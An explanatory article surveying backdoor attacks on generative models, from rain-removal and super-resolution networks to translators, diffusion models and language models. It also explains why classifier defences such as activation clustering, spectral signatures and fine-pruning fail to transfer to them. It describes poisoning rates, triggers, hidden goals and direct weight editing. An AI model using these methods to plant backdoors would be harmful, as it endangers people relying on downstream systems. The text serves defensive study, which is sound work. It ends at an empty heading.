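# Backdoor defences for generative models and why classifier defences fail to transfer

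## What is a backdoor in a generative model?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains or edits into a machine-learning model and that ordinary use does not reveal. Most backdoors are inactive until the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a pattern of pixels or a topic. Research on backdoors began with classifiers, models that give each input one label from a fixed list, and the best-known defences come from that work. A generative model produces a much larger output, such as a picture, a translation, a paragraph or a program. Researchers have since put backdoors into all the main kinds of generative model, and the older defences have often missed them.

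The standard classifier example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to recognise US street signs but to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a particular sticker, the trigger, was on it. On signs without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who judged the network by its accuracy on ordinary photographs would accept it. The backdoor also survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted the network to Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

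Self-driving cars provide a generative example. Raindrops on a camera lens make it harder for a car's software to find other vehicles and read signs, so engineers can use a generative model to remove the rain from the picture first. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues trained such a model on doctored data, and it removed the rain but also turned a red traffic light green. Removing the rain is the primary task, the job the user wants done, and changing the light is the hidden goal, which Ding and colleagues call a by-product. In their simplest version, the red light itself is the only trigger. In another, the light changes only if a certain cartoon pattern appears with it, so a test drive that never passes the pattern would not reveal the attack.

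### The kinds of generator

The rain remover is an image-to-image model, which takes a picture and returns an altered one. Others sharpen low-resolution images, remove noise, add colour to grey photographs or repaint a picture in another style. They learn from pairs of images, one degraded and the other a clean version of it. Many are used as a preprocessing step, so a backdoor in one can also harm the systems that use its output. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, built a noise remover whose output misled an uncompromised downstream classifier when the trigger was present. The attacker in their scenario knows nothing about that classifier.

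Some generators take only random numbers, called noise, and turn them into a sample, such as a face that belongs to nobody. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce such samples while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data, and each improves against the other. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress data into a short code and rebuild it, and can then produce new samples from random codes. Since noise is the only input to these generators, the trigger must be a particular choice of noise. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) state the attacker's aims as two conditions: noise from the trigger set must produce the attacker's target, and noise drawn in the normal way must produce normal samples. If the target looks nothing like normal output, both conditions can hold only when normal sampling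 has zero probability of hitting the trigger, so a user could generate samples for years without seeing the target.

Diffusion models also begin with noise but remove it gradually. Training mixes increasing amounts of noise into a real image. After *t* steps the result is *x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *n*, where *x*₀ is the original image, *n* is random noise and ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. A network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's predictions, about a thousand times in early versions. Text-to-image systems add a prompt that steers every step, so an attacker can put a trigger in the starting noise or in the prompt. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) argue in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that these models are exposed to attack because developers train them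 on data from many open sources and anyone can publish a trained model for others to download.

Encoder-decoder models turn one sequence into another. The encoder reads the whole input, such as a German sentence or a news article, and the decoder writes the translation or summary one token at a time. Developers usually train the model first to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text, and then on examples of its intended task.

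Large language models of the GPT type have no separate encoder. They write essays, answer questions and complete code by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Training starts with a huge scrape of the web and moves on to smaller sets of example answers and human ratings, and poisoned examples can enter at any stage. The families of generative models have also begun to merge. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, covers models that write text by diffusion, filling in masked words over many steps instead of going from left to right.

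### Replacing an answer or adding to it

A classifier usually has one correct label for each input, so a backdoor that changes the label causes an error that anyone with a triggered input and its true label can see. A generative model can have many acceptable outputs for the same input, so a backdoor can change the output without making it wrong. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) demonstrates this with a backdoored summariser that produces favourable summaries whenever an article names a person or company chosen by the attacker. These summaries still score close to normal on standard accuracy measures.

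The rain remover falls somewhere between these cases. Its output is dangerously false in the few pixels that show the light, but the model does what the user asked in the rest of the picture.

Many backdoors in generators do replace the whole output. Jiang and colleagues also trained image-to-image models to return one fixed, unrelated picture when the trigger appears, and intuitions from classifiers hold up fairly well against this kind of attack. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for diffusion models, distinguishes five types of target where classifiers have one. The trigger may produce a fixed image, stamp a patch on the picture, add an object, swap one object for another (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog) or impose a style. An evaluation's result depends heavily on which of these it includes, because catching a fixed image is little evidence that a defence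 can catch an added object.

### How the backdoor gets in

An attacker can poison the training data or tamper with the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and someone else trains the model. If *M* of *N* examples are poisoned, the poison rate is ε = *M*/*N*. In work on classifiers, dirty-label poisoning gives the altered examples wrong labels, while clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and is harder to spot by eye. The rain remover's training examples are pairs of rainy and clear pictures, so there are no labels to falsify. A poisoned pair shows a red light in the rainy picture and a green one in the clear picture, but is otherwise normal.

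Attackers have several ways to reach the training data. Ding and colleagues consider an insider at the car company and an intruder on its training servers. Attackers don't need to break in when a model learns from the web. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers often publish a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what they serve.

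An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models safer as their datasets grew.

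An attacker can also tamper with the model itself instead of the victim's training data. The attacker trains or alters a network and then supplies it to the victim, who may have outsourced the training or downloaded the finished weights, the numbers that training sets, from a public repository. Such downloads are common because training can take so much computation. Rawat and colleagues report that one well-known face generator took up to 40 days of GPU time to train. Malware scanners look for malicious code in a model file, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that in a backdoored model the weights themselves encode the conditional behaviour. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers planted a backdoor without retraining, by editing stored weights directly,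 and that the model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

### What the defender holds

Which defences someone can use depends on their access to the model and its training data. A company that trains its own model has the training data and, after training, the weights. A company that downloads a model has the weights but rarely the data, and a customer who pays for API access can only send queries and read the replies. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also separates the trainer from the recipient. Microsoft's scanner for language models, for example, needs the model files, so it cannot examine a system that is available only through an API.

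Papers on backdoor defences differ in what they mean by "white-box". In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on these defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) use it only for a defender who has the architecture, weights, training procedure and data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses it for a defender who can inspect the weights and internal computations but has never seen the poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues would call that gray-box. In either usage, a defender who can only query the model is black-box.

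Defences often make two further assumptions that are not stated prominently. The first is that the defender has trusted clean examples, which Abad and colleagues describe as standard. The second is that the defender knows something about the attacker's goal. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not the trigger. Microsoft argues that a practical detector should assume nothing about either. The difference between these positions is modest for a classifier, because the attacker can only choose among the labels and the defender can try each in turn, but a generator has no such list of targets.

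### Four defensive jobs and how to score them

Filtering training data means finding and discarding poisoned examples before the final model is trained. Scanning checks whether a finished model contains a backdoor, sometimes by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Screening uses a filter at run time to examine each input and block or alter suspicious ones, so it has to be fast. Repair changes the weights to remove a backdoor while keeping the model useful, usually by pruning neurons, further training on clean data, or both. Some systems combine several of these methods, and some defences alter the training procedure so that a backdoor does not take hold. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% apply after training and 33% during it. Defences that act before training are rare, even though stopping the poison at that stage would avoid the later work.

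Three measures describe any detector, whether it flags training examples, inputs or whole models. Recall is the share of poisoned items it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training pairs are poisoned and a filter flags 150 pairs, 60 of them correctly. Its recall is 60%, its false positive rate is 0.9% (90 of 9,900 clean pairs) and its precision is 40%.

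A filter's precision drops sharply when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose 250 documents in a collection of ten million are poisoned, and a filter catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned. A developer might accept discarding everything flagged, but checking it all by hand would be impractical. High recall doesn't reveal this problem because recall doesn't count false positives.

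The main measure for both attacks and repairs is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Researchers can measure this for a classifier by counting labels, but for a generator someone has to judge whether a summary is favourable or a picture contains the extra object. Researchers usually use another model as the judge, so the measured rate depends partly on that model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a sentiment classifier, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o.

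Evaluators also need to measure how well the model still performs its primary task. For restored images, they commonly report PSNR, which is based on pixel-by-pixel error, and SSIM, which compares local structure; higher is better for both. FID compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a translation or summary shares with versions written by people. Researchers normally compute all of these on clean inputs. Lin and colleagues add a measure for triggered inputs, the preservation success rate, which is how often the output still matches the rest of the prompt when the backdoor is activated. This measure doesn't apply to classifiers that output only a single label.

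Most published scores for defences come from that simpler setting. NIST notes that most mitigations were designed for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. When they retested some of these defences on harder data and stealthier attacks, still using classifiers, performance dropped substantially.

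## How do the classifier defences work, and what do they assume?

Three defences from 2018 became the usual baselines for later work. Activation clustering and spectral signatures filter training data, while fine-pruning repairs a trained model. All three were tested on classifiers, mostly against dirty-label attacks like BadNets.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats both filters as searches for label outliers, meaning examples whose internal representation does not fit their label. For example, a classifier trained on poisoned street signs gives the label "speed limit" to both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first, and the features of a stop sign plus the sticker in the second, so their activations in the layers before the output may differ.

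### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender first trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples. The defender then passes every training example through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer. (On handwritten digits, detection was better with this layer alone than with earlier layers added, probably because early layers represent low-level features that have little to do with the backdoor.) Finally, the defender groups the activation vectors by label, such as "speed limit", and analyses each group separately.

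The vectors have very many dimensions, which makes the distances between near and far points hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues therefore compress each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent factors behind the data. Six or fourteen worked about as well. They then run k-means with *k* = 2 on each group. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

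K-means always returns two clusters, even for a label that contains no poison, so the defender must still decide whether either is poisoned. The simplest test is their relative size. Chen and colleagues expect a label with no poison to split roughly in half and one with 10% poison to split about 10 to 90. A defender who believes an attacker controls at most *p*% of any label can flag a cluster smaller than that.

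Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and the group's score is the average over all points. A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, while a value near 0 means the split is nearly arbitrary. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

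Chen and colleagues also propose exclusionary reclassification, which is slower because it requires training a second network. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed examples. If *l* of them get their original label and *p* get the most common other label, the cluster's score is *l*/*p*. Clean examples should mostly keep their label, which gives a score well above 1. Stop signs that the attacker had labelled as speed limits should be classified as stop signs, since the new network has not learned to associate the sticker with speed limits, and the score should be close to 0.

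The original results were close to perfect. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack added a small pattern to the corner of an image and labelled it as the next digit up. When 10% of each class was poisoned, clustering the network's representations put 99.97% of the images on the correct side. Clustering the raw pixels put only 58.6% there, so the separation came from the representations rather than the images themselves. On LISA, a collection of US traffic signs, the attack added a post-it note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs, and the method made no errors at 15% or 33% poison. Chen and colleagues could not test much lower rates there, because the network did not learn the backdoor when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the attack added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative, and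 the method again made no errors at 10% poison.

A class can also contain natural subgroups, and k-means might separate those instead of separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Their explanation is that training forces the network to distinguish a 4 from a 9, because they have different labels, but not a 7 from a 9 once those share a label. The activations of a poisoned 4 therefore stay close to those of other 4s and far from those of the class it was added to. On this account, the method works largely because the poisoned examples have the wrong label.

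Identifying the poisoned cluster was harder than separating the clusters. Reclassification worked in every test, with poisoned clusters scoring between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones 3.5 or more. Cluster size was less reliable, since one clean class of digits split 30 to 70 and a poisoned class of warning signs split 29 to 71. The silhouette score for those warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reclassification, even though it takes more computation.

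Cluster size is still a popular criterion. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two filters for medical images, adds a size cut-off for the smaller cluster because every clean class would otherwise produce a false positive. Some false positives remain even with the cut-off.

After finding the poisoned examples, a defender can delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues found it quicker to give the examples their true labels and continue training. On an MNIST model with 33% poison, this took 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. Error rates on a test set of clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to 1.6% or less. This repair assumes that each poisoned example has a true label that the defender can restore.

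### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the suspect data and sort the activations by label, but they give each example a score instead of forming clusters. For one label, the steps are:

1. Compute the average activation vector and subtract it from every example's vector. This is called centring.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector, *v*. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most.
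3. Project each centred vector onto *v* and square the result. In symbols, the score of example *xᵢ* is *τᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̂*) · *v*)², where *R*(*xᵢ*) is its activation vector and *R̂* is the average.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If the defender thinks that there are at most *m* poisoned examples, 1.5*m* examples go.

After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

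A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and that six training examples share a label, with activations (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0), (−1,0), (0,0) and (6,0). Five of the points huddle around the origin, and the last one is poisoned. The average is (1,0), so the centred points are (−1,1), (−1,−1), (0,0), (−2,0), (−1,0) and (5,0). Their squared horizontal coordinates add up to 32 and their squared vertical coordinates to 2, and the products of the two coordinates cancel out, so the top direction is horizontal. Squaring the horizontal coordinates gives the scores:

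| Activation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (−1,1) | 1 |
| (0,−1) | (−1,−1) | 1 |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (−1,0) | (−2,0) | 4 |
| (0,0) | (−1,0) | 1 |
| (6,0) | (5,0) | 25 |

The poisoned point clearly has the highest score. It also pulls the average towards itself, which gives the clean point on the far side, (−1,0), the second-highest score. With *m* = 1, the rule is to remove one and a half examples, so a defender who rounds up also removes that clean point.

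The removal rule is wasteful because it applies to every label, whether or not the label contains poison. CIFAR-10 has ten labels with 5,000 training images each. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one of them, the algorithm as written discards 750 images from each label, or 7,500 in all. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so precision is below 7% even with perfect recall. The discarded images are therefore of little use for determining whether an attack took place.

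Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. Let *D* be the distribution of clean activation vectors for one label and *W* the distribution of poisoned ones, with averages *μ_D* and *μ_W*. Let ε be the poisoned share of that label, which has to be below one half. (This is a rate within one label. In CIFAR-10, 5% of a label is only about 0.5% of the whole training set.) Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either distribution in any direction. The poison is separable if

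‖*μ_D* − *μ_W*‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The left side is the squared distance between the two averages. The right side grows when the activations are more spread out or poison is rarer. At ε = 10%, the averages must be at least √60 σ (about 7.7σ) apart.

Clean and poisoned examples are "separable" if there is a cut-off *t* such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than *t* from the overall average along the top direction, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie closer than *t*. Recall at this cut-off is therefore above 1 − ε. Precision is only guaranteed to exceed one half, since there could be nearly as many clean examples beyond *t* as poisoned ones.

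The proof uses the variance that the poison adds to the data. Mixing two populations with different averages adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between those averages, where Δ is *μ_D* − *μ_W*. When the condition holds, this is more than 3σ², whereas the spread within the populations contributes at most σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie close to the line from the clean average to the poisoned one. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any population can lie far from its own average, so the clean and poisoned examples are mostly separated along this direction.

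In the six-point example, the clean points have a variance of 0.4 in every direction and ε is 1/6, so the squared distance must be at least 14.4, and it is 36. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the poisoned point moved to (2,0), the squared distance would be only 4, but the point would still have the highest score, 2.8 compared with 1.8 for the highest-scoring clean point. The proof assumes the distributions are fully known. For a finite training set, the constant in the condition rises from 6 to 10, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as ε grows.

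Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L, and 250 or 500 poisoned images (5% or 10%) were added to the target label. In the main experiments with 500 images, the attack succeeded on about 90% to 100% of triggered test images before filtering, and the filter missed at most 7 poisoned images. After retraining, the rate at which triggered images received the attacker's label was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean images. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

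The filter missed the most poisoned images when the attack was weakest. In one run with 250 poisoned images of planes labelled as birds, the attack succeeded only 74% of the time, and 57 of the poisoned images survived the filter. In runs with success rates above 95%, between 0 and 4 survived. Tran and colleagues suggest an explanation. Because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training amplifies the activations that respond to it, which both strengthens the backdoor and pushes the poisoned examples away from the rest.

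Tran and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Adding poisoned cars to the images labelled "cat" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method failed on raw pixels, and clean and poisoned images overlapped on simpler statistics such as the length of each activation vector. The method still worked on a more varied class. When they merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added poisoned cars, the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

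### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a different victim, one who has outsourced the training. Inspecting the data does not help this victim, because the attacker can poison the data after receiving it. However, the victim has a set of clean examples that the attacker never saw.

The defence starts from a finding in the BadNets work that triggered images activated some neurons that were dormant (output zero) on clean images. These networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass the input on. The backdoor seemed to occupy capacity that the primary task did not use, which suggested that a defender could remove it without much harm.

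The defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer of an image or speech classifier. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks accuracy on clean examples after each removal. Liu and colleagues observed three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them had no effect. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and removing them made the attack success rate fall sharply while accuracy held. The remaining neurons were needed for the primary task, so removing them reduced accuracy. Without knowing the trigger, the defender cannot tell when the second phase ends, and so stops when accuracy starts to fall.

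Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored classifiers. The face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker. The speech recogniser misclassified spoken digits when a certain noise was present, and the traffic-sign detector misclassified any sign with a post-it note on it. The attacks used a lot of poisoned data. The speech attack added 300 triggered recordings to 3,000 clean ones, and the traffic-sign attack added a triggered copy of every training image. Pruning until accuracy had dropped by 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

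They then found that an attacker who expected pruning could get round it. They trained networks in which the backdoor and the primary task shared the same neurons, so removing dormant neurons did not affect the backdoor. On the face recogniser, the backdoor now survived until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%, which is too low for the network to be useful.

Their answer was to follow pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because training adjusts only those neurons that the examples activate, and clean examples leave the backdoor's neurons dormant. Pruning removes exactly those neurons. If the backdoor instead shares neurons with the primary task, clean examples do activate them, and fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. Each step covers the case that the other misses. Attack success rates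 were as follows, with "shared" marking the attack designed to survive pruning:

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

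Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it rose on traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack was the hardest to remove, partly because the attacker wanted any wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues counted every misreading of a triggered sign as a success for the attack. Fine-tuning took only minutes, while training some large networks from scratch takes days. Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence was guaranteed to work. They note that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning does not lead away from the backdoor, and that they had tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons.

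### Conditions for success

These results depend on conditions that held in the original experiments, and some attacks on classifiers already break them.

Both filters assume that examples are sorted by label, because they compare each example only with others that share its label. If a defender pooled all of CIFAR-10, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect differences such as those between animals and vehicles, and a few hundred poisoned images would hardly affect it. The method has since been applied to other kinds of data, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still describes the calculation label by label. The rain remover's training pairs have no labels, so they can't be sorted this way.

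Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples are a sizeable minority within one label. It uses k-means, which copes badly with clusters of very unequal size, and takes the smaller cluster to be the poisoned one. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) tested the size-based version on MNIST over a wide range of poison rates. This version worked well when poison made up 20% to 30% of the class, but could not defend against rates below 10%. Above 50%, it flagged the clean images instead. No single cut-off worked at every rate, and a defender does not know the rate in advance. Spectral signatures also need an estimate of the rate, to decide how many examples to remove.

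One assumption is that the attack gives poisoned examples the wrong label. Chen and colleagues' explanation of why their defence works depends on poisoned examples resembling a class other than the one on their label, and clean-label poisoning removes that mismatch. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images among 800. The test made detection easier by specifying which class was poisoned and allowing the defence to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the defence still found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half.

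The filters assume that the network has a layer that summarises each input in a short vector and separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Classifiers usually have such a layer just before the output, but even there the separation can fail. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the poison in similar attacks. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, by Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, provides broader evidence. Across six attacks, activation clustering had an average recall of 97% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 32%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, its recall fell to 25%, and to 0.3% against BadNets, the attack it was designed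 for. Jebreel and colleagues found that the gap between clean and poisoned images was often widest in an earlier layer.

Pruning assumes that *backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs*. Liu and colleagues showed that this is not always true in the same paper that introduced fine-pruning. A backdoor can work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or through how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires. Against such a backdoor, the defence relies on fine-tuning, which works only if training on the clean examples changes the weights that carry the hidden goal.

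## What happened when they were tried on image and translation models?

Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of these defences on generators in *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, the published version of the rain-remover study. They put backdoors into three models that a self-driving car might use: the rain remover, an image sharpener and a translator. Fine-pruning and activation clustering both failed on poisoned image models. For the translator, they report only the attack and no test of a defence.

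### Three models and their hidden goals

The rain remover is the DeRaindrop network. Qian, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Generative Adversarial Network for Raindrop Removal from A Single Image*, trained it on photographs taken through two identical panes of glass, one sprayed with water and one clean. One part of the network marks where the drops are and another repaints the picture, while a discriminator classifies the result as real or fake during training. Their released dataset has 861 training pairs, so a poison rate of 6.25% means about 54 altered pairs.

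The image sharpener, RCAN, comes from *Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Residual Channel Attention Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018). It performs super-resolution, turning a small picture into a larger, more detailed one, and its training set has 800 photographs. The translator is OpenNMT, an open-source encoder-decoder system, which Ding and colleagues trained on paired English and German sentences.

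The attacks on image models had the hidden goal of changing traffic lights and speed-limit signs, with or without a separate trigger. In triggered attacks, half of the poisoned pairs lacked the trigger and showed the light or sign unchanged, which taught the model to make the change only when the trigger was present. A detector that looks for false outputs would therefore find none in those pairs.

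The translator learned to translate the warning "Falling rock" as the German for "speed limit 100 km/h". In the triggered version, it translated "trillion" as "Millionen" only when the number before it was 2.

| Model | Hidden goal | Poison rate | Loss on the primary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRaindrop | red light to green | 6.25% | SSIM 0.13%, PSNR 0.66% |
| DeRaindrop | red light to green, with trigger | 6.25% | SSIM 0.35%, PSNR 1.56% |
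| DeRaindrop | speed limit 30 to 80 | 6.25% | SSIM 0.01%, PSNR 0.73% |
| RCAN | changed light | 20% | SSIM 0.02%, PSNR 0.13% |
| RCAN | changed sign | 20% | SSIM 0.00%, PSNR 0.08% |
| RCAN | changed sign, with trigger | 20% | SSIM 0.06%, PSNR 0.18% |
| OpenNMT | "Falling rock" to a speed limit | 0.03% | BLEU 0.86% |
| OpenNMT | "trillion" to "Millionen", with trigger | 0.08% or 0.82% | BLEU 0.03% |

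The last column gives the fall in each score as a percentage of the clean model's score. SSIM (structural similarity) and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measure image quality, and BLEU measures translation quality. All the falls are small, although the PSNR percentages understate the change because decibels are logarithmic. Qian and colleagues report a PSNR of 31.57 decibels for the original DeRaindrop. A fall of 1.56% from there is about half a decibel, or roughly 12% more squared error. The backdoored network would still score higher than Pix2Pix, an older general-purpose model that scored 30.14 in the same comparison.

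It is harder to tell how reliably the hidden goals worked, because Ding and colleagues give no attack success rate for the image models. They measure how much closer the output is to the attacker's target than the input was. By SSIM, this gain was 61% to 66% for traffic lights in the attacks above but only 5% to 10% for signs. The sign attacks may still have worked well, since a "30" sign already looks much like an "80" sign and leaves little room for improvement. These gains are averages, so they cannot show what share of the lights or signs changed.

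The study also gives two poison rates for the "trillion" attack, 0.82% of the dataset in the text and 0.082% in the table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table also lists 0.0014% of all words as altered. At a poison rate of 0.082%, that is about one word in 59 within the poisoned pairs, which is plausible for an attack that changes one word in a pair of sentences. At 0.82%, it would be about one in 590. The text and table also differ on whether the triggered RCAN attack added one or two signs per image. Neither discrepancy affects the defence tests.

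### Fine-pruning

When Ding and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the backdoored DeRaindrop model, image quality fell before the defence removed the hidden goal. In sample outputs after the defence, some red lights came out black instead of green. In the original fine-pruning experiments, the defence had barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

The black lights also make it harder to score a repair. An evaluator who counted only green lights as successful attacks would record an improvement, but the car still would not detect a red light. The defence had blocked the exact output the attacker wanted without restoring the correct one.

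Ding and colleagues give too little detail to show how bad the trade-off was. They plot SSIM and PSNR against the fraction of neurons pruned, up to about 30%, and in the caption they treat that fraction as the extent to which the hidden goal had been eliminated. They don't plot the strength of the hidden goal, so a defender cannot tell how much image quality would be lost for a given reduction in it. They also don't report how many clean images they used or how long they retrained the network, even though retraining is the step that is supposed to remove a backdoor that shares neurons with the primary task. The experiment shows that one application of fine-pruning failed on one generator, but longer or better-tuned retraining might have done more.

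### Activation clustering

For the second test, Ding and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues' original method, but they couldn't sort the training pairs by label first because the pairs had no labels.

The method needed a lot of memory, 40 GB for 800 image pairs. Each pair took about 50 MB, or about 12 million numbers at four bytes each. Image generators produce so many because they must preserve detail across the whole picture. Most of RCAN's layers, for example, hold 64 numbers for every input pixel.

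The clusters were also useless for finding the poison, since on average each contained about half of it. If the clean pairs also split evenly, discarding one cluster would work no better than discarding half the pairs at random. With DeRaindrop's 861 pairs, a defender would lose about 430 pairs and remove only 27 of the 54 poisoned ones.

This result is an average, which leaves some room for doubt. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so if all the poison fell into the first cluster in some runs and the second in others, each would still hold half the poison on average, even though every run had separated it perfectly. Ding and colleagues also plotted the activations using PCA and t-SNE, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The poisoned and clean examples were hard to tell apart in these plots, which makes such perfect separation unlikely.

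Ding and colleagues do not say which attack they used for this test, and the poison rate could have affected the result. In Guo, Tondi and Barni's tests, size-based clustering failed even on classifiers when the poison rate was below 10%, so a failure at DeRaindrop's 6.25% might have little to do with generators. However, the 800 pairs in the memory figure match RCAN's training set, which Ding and colleagues poisoned at 20%, a rate at which clustering works well on classifiers. If this was the dataset they tested, a low poison rate does not explain the failure.

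Ding and colleagues discuss spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) as a single line of defence based on clustering activations, and they chose Chen's method for the evaluation. They report no spectral scores, so the study does not directly test spectral signatures. It does offer a hint, because the first axis of a PCA plot is the direction of greatest variation, which spectral signatures uses to score examples. If poisoned and clean examples overlap along that axis, their scores should overlap too. Confirming this would take recall and false positive rates at a range of cut-offs, which Ding and colleagues do not give for either method.

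Ding and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor in a classifier must change the last few layers conspicuously to force a wrong label. Those layers also produce fairly short vectors that represent the input's content with little noise. They argue that none of this is true of generators. The memory use and the plots are consistent with their account, but they did not test it by varying the layer or the size of the hidden goal.

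### Training on random crops

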